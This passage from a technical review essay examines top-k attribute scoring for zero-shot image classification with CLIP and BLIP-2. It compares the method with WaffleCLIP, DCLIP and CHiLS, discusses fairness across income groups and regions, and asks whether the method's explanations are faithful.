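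On GeoDE, nearly all of the gain over the standard method can be achieved without describing any variety of the objects. With BLIP-2, WaffleCLIP was slightly behind the paper's method on the worst region but ahead on the worst 20% of classes (74.11% against 73.08%) and of subpopulations (72.56% against 71.22%). On Dollar Street with CLIP, however, WaffleCLIP added only 0.21 points for the worst income group, so meaningful descriptions, the top-k rule or both seem to have made a real difference there.

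The paper's tables have no error bars, which makes small leads like these hard to interpret. For a region with 10,300 photographs and an accuracy of 89%, the standard error is about 0.3 points. If a Dollar Street income group had 5,000 photographs and an accuracy of 35%, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. These estimates are rough. The methods classify the same photographs, which makes differences between them more reliable, but photographs from one home resemble each other, which makes every figure less reliable. The CLIP gain of 2.45 points is probably more than noise, but WaffleCLIP's lead of 0.27 points with BLIP-2 may not be.

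Vicuna's lists also add randomness to the results. The researchers averaged WaffleCLIP over ten random draws of words but report no comparable repeats of their own method with new lists.

### The other datasets, and the collapse of CHiLS

Across the eight datasets and both VLMs, top-k scoring beat the standard method by 1.53 points in overall accuracy and by 2.67 points on the worst 20% of subpopulations. The argument about unusual instances predicts this larger gain on the hard cases. CHiLS came second on both measures, although four of the eight datasets were the ImageNet subsets on which it had been most effective.

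On the held-out datasets, the lead over the standard method was 1.81 points with CLIP and 0.56 with BLIP-2. Their classes are mostly narrow, such as single breeds of dog, so a list of varieties helps less. With BLIP-2, top-k scoring did worse than the standard method on pets (63.42% against 65.33%), aircraft and one of the ImageNet variants. With CLIP, it did worse only on pets, by about half a point.

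CHiLS's average of 31.41% on the held-out datasets with CLIP looks like a crushing defeat, but it is the result of a numerical failure. CHiLS scored 0.11% on ImageNet, where random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, and it failed in the same way on all four variants. Moayeri and colleagues suspect rounding errors. CHiLS multiplies a probability from a softmax over 1,000 classes by one from a softmax over about 11,000 classes and subclasses. A typical product is therefore

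$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{11{,}000} \approx 9 \times 10^{-8}.$$

If CLIP's similarities, which mostly span about 0.2, enter the softmax unscaled, the largest probability is only about e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times the smallest, so all the products are close together. 16-bit numbers can't represent such differences, because their smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the next is twice that. If the program used them, nearly every class's product would round to one of those two values, and the choice of class would be nearly random.

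The researchers note that rescaling the softmax would probably fix the problem, but they kept the original procedure, so the CLIP average doesn't show whether CHiLS's idea is worse. Where CHiLS worked, top-k scoring still beat it, but by about a point or less. On the four held-out datasets where CHiLS worked with CLIP, its mean accuracy was 70.60%, compared with 71.66% for top-k scoring and 69.61% for the standard method. With BLIP-2, where CHiLS didn't collapse, it finished 0.28 points behind top-k scoring over all nine datasets.

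### Descriptions that match the test

The attribute lists include income levels, continents and countries, and Dollar Street is scored by income and region. The method never sees an image's income label, so this isn't cheating. But the researchers knew that income and region mattered and gave the classifier words for them. A user whose images vary in some other way would have to anticipate that variation or hope that Vicuna's general lists cover it. The paper doesn't report Dollar Street results without the income and region lists, which would show how much of the gain depends on them.

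The researchers took some care not to fit the method to the tests. They did not tune the queries to the datasets, and they fixed the whole method before running the nine held-out tests. They did try two values of k, but this is a small departure because both gave similar results. The held-out gains are therefore good evidence that the method raises accuracy with CLIP on images it wasn't designed around. None of the nine datasets has the labels needed to measure fairness across incomes or regions, so the fairness claim depends on Dollar Street and GeoDE, and mostly on the CLIP result for Dollar Street.

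### Better training data as an alternative

Another approach is to train the VLM on more varied data instead of giving it more descriptions. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a VLM trained on a mixture of English and multilingual data, which *No Filter* (2024) had examined as a way to make VLMs more culturally diverse. At one model size, accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% for the original SigLIP to 55.2%. That gain of 3.1 points is larger than the 1.19 points that top-k scoring added to CLIP's overall accuracy. But when the researchers broke down Dollar Street by income and GeoDE by region, they found "very minor benefits, or no benefits", so the gaps between groups barely changed.

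SigLIP 2's 55.2% is not directly comparable with the 52.70% for CLIP with top-k scoring. The SigLIP 2 test maps 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet classes, following Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, and some of the matches are poor. In the mapping that Richards and colleagues print, "roof" becomes "tile roof" and "home" becomes "manufactured home". A photo of a thatched roof is marked correct only if the classifier labels it "tile roof", which could make the measured income gap larger than the real one. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this problem by using Dollar Street's own class names.

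Adding more data of the same kind has limited effect on GeoDE. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the error rate on GeoDE was 6.0% after training on 1 billion examples, 4.9% after 10 billion and 4.8% after 100 billion. Over the same increases in data, the error rate for predicting the region where a photograph was taken, using a few labelled examples, fell from 54.6% to 47.6% and then to 44.7%. SigLIP 2 also improved at this task, from 36.2% accuracy to 44.4%. An encoder that captures more about where a photograph was taken might make better use of descriptions that name a region, so better data and better text could complement each other, though neither paper tests that combination.

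*Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) also works on the text side, adding a country's name and a language model's descriptions of how objects look there to CLIP's prompts. This raised accuracy on GeoNet, another geographically varied set of photographs. Moayeri's method instead gives the classifier many countries at once, and which ones count depends on the image.

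Training on labelled photographs reduced these gaps the most. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street images. The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 17.12 points to 5.47 on Dollar Street, and from 4.86 to 1.64 on the GeoDE classes that overlap with it, although the training included no GeoDE images. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues also retrained a classifier on Dollar Street and tested it on homes that were not in the training set. Its top-five accuracy averaged 75.0% and was about the same in every income quarter. Some of the improvement on Dollar Street comes from learning its labels in place of the rough ImageNet matches, but that can't easily explain the smaller gap on GeoDE. A zero-shot user has no such photographs, and these two datasets cover only a few hundred kinds of object. For other objects, the user can choose a better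 encoder or write better descriptions, but the evidence so far is that each leaves most of the income gap in place.

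## What the named attributes explain, from gibbons to rugs

Moayeri and colleagues argue that top-k scoring can show why a classifier got a photograph of a stove wrong, which accuracy figures can't, because every answer comes with the 16 descriptions that produced the winning score. They call these lists faithful explanations, meaning that each list contains exactly what the program used to compute the answer. Menon and Vondrick had made a similar claim for DCLIP, contrasting it with heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that seem to have mattered. Heatmap methods work backwards from a finished decision, so they may not reflect how the network reached it.

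### The list behind each answer

The published examples show the four closest descriptions for images that the standard method got wrong. These are four of them:

| Standard answer | Top-k answer | Closest descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Fox | "arctic fox", "white fox", "soft furred fox", "curled up in a den" |
| Fig | Pear | "pear butter", "pear compote", "with a wedding cake", "pear garnish" |
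| Furniture | Clock | "ticking on a table", "sitting on a shelf", "table clock", "with a table" |
| Garlic | Tulip | "fringed tulip", "next to a stamens", "rembrandt tulip", "close-up tulip" |

The fox list is what a user would hope to see. The others are odder, since an image can't show a clock ticking, and stamens are part of a tulip. All these images are unusual members of their classes, so Moayeri and colleagues suggest finding unusual cases automatically by looking through the images on which the two classifiers disagree.

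Moayeri et al. contrast their lists with DCLIP, which has one set of general descriptors for every image of a class, and with WaffleCLIP, whose random words explain nothing. This slightly overstates the difference from DCLIP. In DCLIP, Menon and Vondrick show each descriptor's similarity to the image being classified, so the scores vary by image even though the descriptors are fixed for each class. They also show the scores of a rejected class, which help explain why it was rejected.

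A top-k explanation should also include the losing class. The fox list explains the score of "fox", but "fox" won only because it scored higher than "wolf", which has 16 descriptions of its own. With both lists, a user can remove a description and calculate exactly how the result changes. In the invented purée photograph at k = 2, pear beat moss by 0.265 to 0.260. Without "puréed pear", the pear score falls to 0.215 and moss wins.

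Two lists of 16 make 32 descriptions, which may be as many as people can use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found through user studies that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Moayeri and colleagues cite this work in favor of short lists but ran no user study themselves, so it is unknown whether their lists help anyone spot a wrong answer or repair a classifier.

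### Tracing a mistake

According to Moayeri and colleagues, a user can trace a wrong answer either to the language model, which wrote a description that doesn't fit the class, or to the VLM, which failed to recognize a description that does. They give no worked example, but Menon and Vondrick found both kinds of mistake in DCLIP.

GPT-3 described the ImageNet class "Vespa", a make of scooter, as a wasp, because *vespa* is Italian for wasp. Anyone who reads the list of attributes can see the problem, and changing the class name to "Vespa scooter" fixes it. GPT-3 also described jackfruit by its taste and smell, which is accurate but doesn't help classify a photograph.

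CLIP's mistakes are harder to spot because the text looks fine. "Jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched jaguars, but especially stock photos of them, apparently because "stocky" contains "stock". Two of the ten best matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" were Chow Chows, a breed of dog. Menon and Vondrick suspect this is partly because the breed's Chinese name contains the word for lion.

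For a top-k classifier, the user would start with the list of descriptions for the wrongly predicted class and check whether each is true of that class. If one isn't, the error came from the language model. If it is true of the class but absent from the picture, as "puréed pear" was for the invented cushion of moss, the error came from the VLM. Sometimes a description is both true and visible but causes an error because it fits two classes. The user should also read the list for the correct class, in case the language model never described the variety in the photograph.

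### Gibbons, rugs and errors foreseen

The named attributes can reveal overlaps between classes before the classifier processes any images. One ImageNet subset includes the classes "ape" and "monkey", and Vicuna listed the gibbon as a kind of both. Gibbons are apes, but they are smaller than most apes and look more like monkeys. Standard zero-shot accuracy was 14% on gibbons and 93.5% on other apes.

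The double listing didn't cause that failure, because the standard method doesn't use Vicuna's lists, but it was a sign that gibbons are easy to confuse with monkeys. It could also hurt top-k scoring. If nearly the same "gibbon" vector is among the 16 closest for both classes, it adds about the same amount to both scores, so the difference between them depends mostly on the other 15 descriptions. The paper doesn't report how accurate top-k scoring was on gibbons.

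In the second example, Vicuna listed a rug among the objects found with beds, but "rug" is also a class in the dataset, so a bedroom photograph could match both classes. Moayeri and colleagues couldn't check whether this caused errors, because the dataset has no labels for beds with rugs.

These are only two cases, and only the gibbon comes with an accuracy figure. The paper doesn't measure how many overlaps point to real errors or how many errors an overlap would reveal. False alarms could be common, since the lists of objects and backgrounds for 1,000 classes must mention many other classes. Overlaps would also miss some failures. For example, the standard method fails to recognize many king penguins, but no class other than "bird" is likely to list penguins. The ImageNet subsets have labelled subclasses, so comparing accuracy on subclasses with and without an overlap would test the idea.

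Moayeri and colleagues found nothing inaccurate in a sample of 300 of Vicuna's answers, yet they acknowledge that the gibbon listing was an error. Reading a random sample is a poor way to find rare mistakes, but comparing lists across classes revealed this one.

Their main defence is that top-k scoring ignores most bad descriptions, and the user can see any that do affect the score because they must be on the list. They also concede that VLMs can fail to recognize a variety even when the text names it, and that there is no way to predict when this will happen. They hope that better uncertainty estimates will allow such descriptions to be removed automatically.

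### Exact arithmetic, uncertain meaning

A faithful list shows which texts were close to the image, but not why. Even if the pear photograph contains no cake, "with a wedding cake" contributed to the score, so the explanation is faithful. A top-k classifier with random words would also produce faithful lists, but it wouldn't help the user to learn that "pear, foot loud" was a close match.

Random words raised WaffleCLIP's average accuracy as much as real descriptions raised DCLIP's, so higher accuracy alone isn't evidence that CLIP used the descriptions' meaning. Roth and colleagues also gave every class the same random selection of GPT-3's descriptors, so a class could be scored on features it doesn't have. Average accuracy was 58.16%, compared with 58.56% when each class had its own descriptors.

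Real descriptions have a different effect from noise. They changed more of CLIP's answers than random words did, even on datasets where random words gave higher accuracy. Using both together worked better than using random words alone. Roth and colleagues still think the effect is mostly another form of averaging over noise.

They got clearer evidence of meaning from broad categories. Adding the word "food" to prompts for dishes, and similar words for other datasets, raised plain CLIP's average from 57.34% to 58.96%, and swapping these words between datasets usually lowered accuracy. (Birds were an exception. CLIP did slightly better when the prompt called them "land use".)

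The top-k lists may still be meaningful, since adding "molten" to "cake" improved CLIP's rankings. But that test used true attributes, and an explanation is most useful when nobody has checked the attributes.

### Taking away the class name

Most descriptions include the class name, so "pear garnish" may match an image because of "pear" alone. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) removed the class name from every description, used it once on its own, and chose the weighting between name and descriptions that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. They then compared a language model's own descriptions for each class with descriptions selected using CLIP's responses to sample images.

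Their selection method first uses class names to find an image's three most likely classes. For each of the three, it picks the descriptions that match sample images of that class better than those of the other two. The results, in percent, were:

| Texts used for scoring | ImageNet | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 61.87 | 51.69 | 62.81 |
| Name and the language model's descriptions | 61.99 | 51.79 | 62.97 |
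| Name and selected descriptions | 62.57 | 53.80 | 66.37 |
| The language model's descriptions only | 11.65 | 3.47 | 3.19 |
| Selected descriptions only | 50.10 | 41.53 | 51.52 |

Adding the language model's descriptions to the class name raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points on these three datasets. Without the name, the descriptions did far better than randomly assigned ones, which scored 0.08% on ImageNet, so they carry some information, though very little compared with the name.

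Ma and colleagues conclude that well-chosen descriptions help through their meaning. The last row of the table overstates this, because the selected descriptions were used only to choose among three classes already picked out using the names. The selection also needs labelled images, which a zero-shot user doesn't have. Selecting from a pool of texts that the paper labels "Random" still gave 66.12% on flowers, almost as high as selecting from GPT-3's descriptions. If those texts were random strings, selection with labelled images can find useful texts that mean nothing. But on satellite images, GPT-3's pool gave 49.89% and the random pool 40.82%, so meaning probably did matter there.

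They found that with selected descriptions, using only the best match did about as well as using the average, or better, which is encouraging for top-k scoring. Roth and colleagues had found that using only the best match lowered DCLIP's accuracy.

### Which texts CLIP prefers

In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) looked for the texts that VLMs match most strongly. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its description of a class was close to images of that class. A penalty kept the text from drifting too far from ordinary language. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions by whether they contained any information about the class, and whether that information was visual.

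The experiment covered seven VLMs and six datasets, and the learned descriptions beat CLIP's 80 templates in 33 of the 42 combinations. In 26 of those 33, much of the gain came from texts with no information about the class, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by its name. Informative descriptions helped on their own in 19 cases, and in 15 of these, facts that no photograph shows directly, such as where a bird lives, played a large part.

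CLIP's accuracy on flowers was 63.31% with the templates, 72.19% with the uninformative texts and 73.77% with the informative ones. The informative texts about appearance gave only 66.92%, while the rest gave 73.54%.

This makes sense for a model trained to match pictures with captions from the internet, since captions often mention things that aren't visible. So a user can't assume that a description on a top-k list refers to something in the picture. "Ticking on a table" may match a clock just because people write that way about clocks.

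The lists also depend on the VLM. For flowers, the texts that raised similarity in CLIP often mentioned family and size, while those for ALIGN, a VLM from Google, more often mentioned parts and color. One limit of the experiment is that it favored any text that raised similarity, so it shows what can raise a VLM's scores but not how often Vicuna's much plainer descriptions work in the same way. Another is that ChatGPT's sorting agreed with a manual check about 87% of the time.

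### Later ways to explain CLIP

Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, object that lists of descriptors consist only of text and are matched to the whole image. Their method divides the main object into parts, marks each part with a red circle or blurs everything around it, and uses CLIP to pick the description that fits best. A user can then see which part of a dog goes with "a long snout". But the method builds this explanation separately from the prediction, so it is not exact in the way a top-k list is, and it still relies on CLIP to match parts with words.

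A method from 2026 keeps the exactness. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, convert CLIP's embeddings into scores on thousands of concepts, such as "feathers" or "a vibrant blue color". If an image x and a class c have scores $x_j$ and $c_j$ on concept j, the class's total is

$$s_c(x) = \sum_j x_j c_j,$$

so each product is that concept's exact contribution. The conversion starts from CLIP's own text embeddings of the concepts. Training then balances two aims, which are to stay close to those embeddings and to reproduce CLIP's predictions.

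Ozdemir and colleagues also call their explanations faithful by construction, and those explanations have the same problem. The top concepts for one picture of the sea included a hammock that wasn't there, and those for cardinals, which are red birds, included "a pack of dholes", a kind of wild dog. When training put 100 times more weight on reproducing CLIP's predictions, accuracy rose by about a point, but the top concept for an indigo bunting, a blue bird, changed from a sensible one to "a whiptail lizard", even though both versions were equally faithful.

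The explanations are exact for the new classifier, but that classifier doesn't always agree with CLIP. On ImageNet, its combined score for classes used in training and classes held out was 48.1%, compared with 53.0% for CLIP. The full explanation also covers thousands of concepts, and the user sees only ten of them, whereas a top-k list of 16 is complete for its class.

Ozdemir and colleagues checked whether a concept was in the picture, which Moayeri and colleagues did not do. In photographs of indigo buntings, the spot that best matched "a blue-gray body" was on the bird 96.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". They ran this check on only one species and two concepts.
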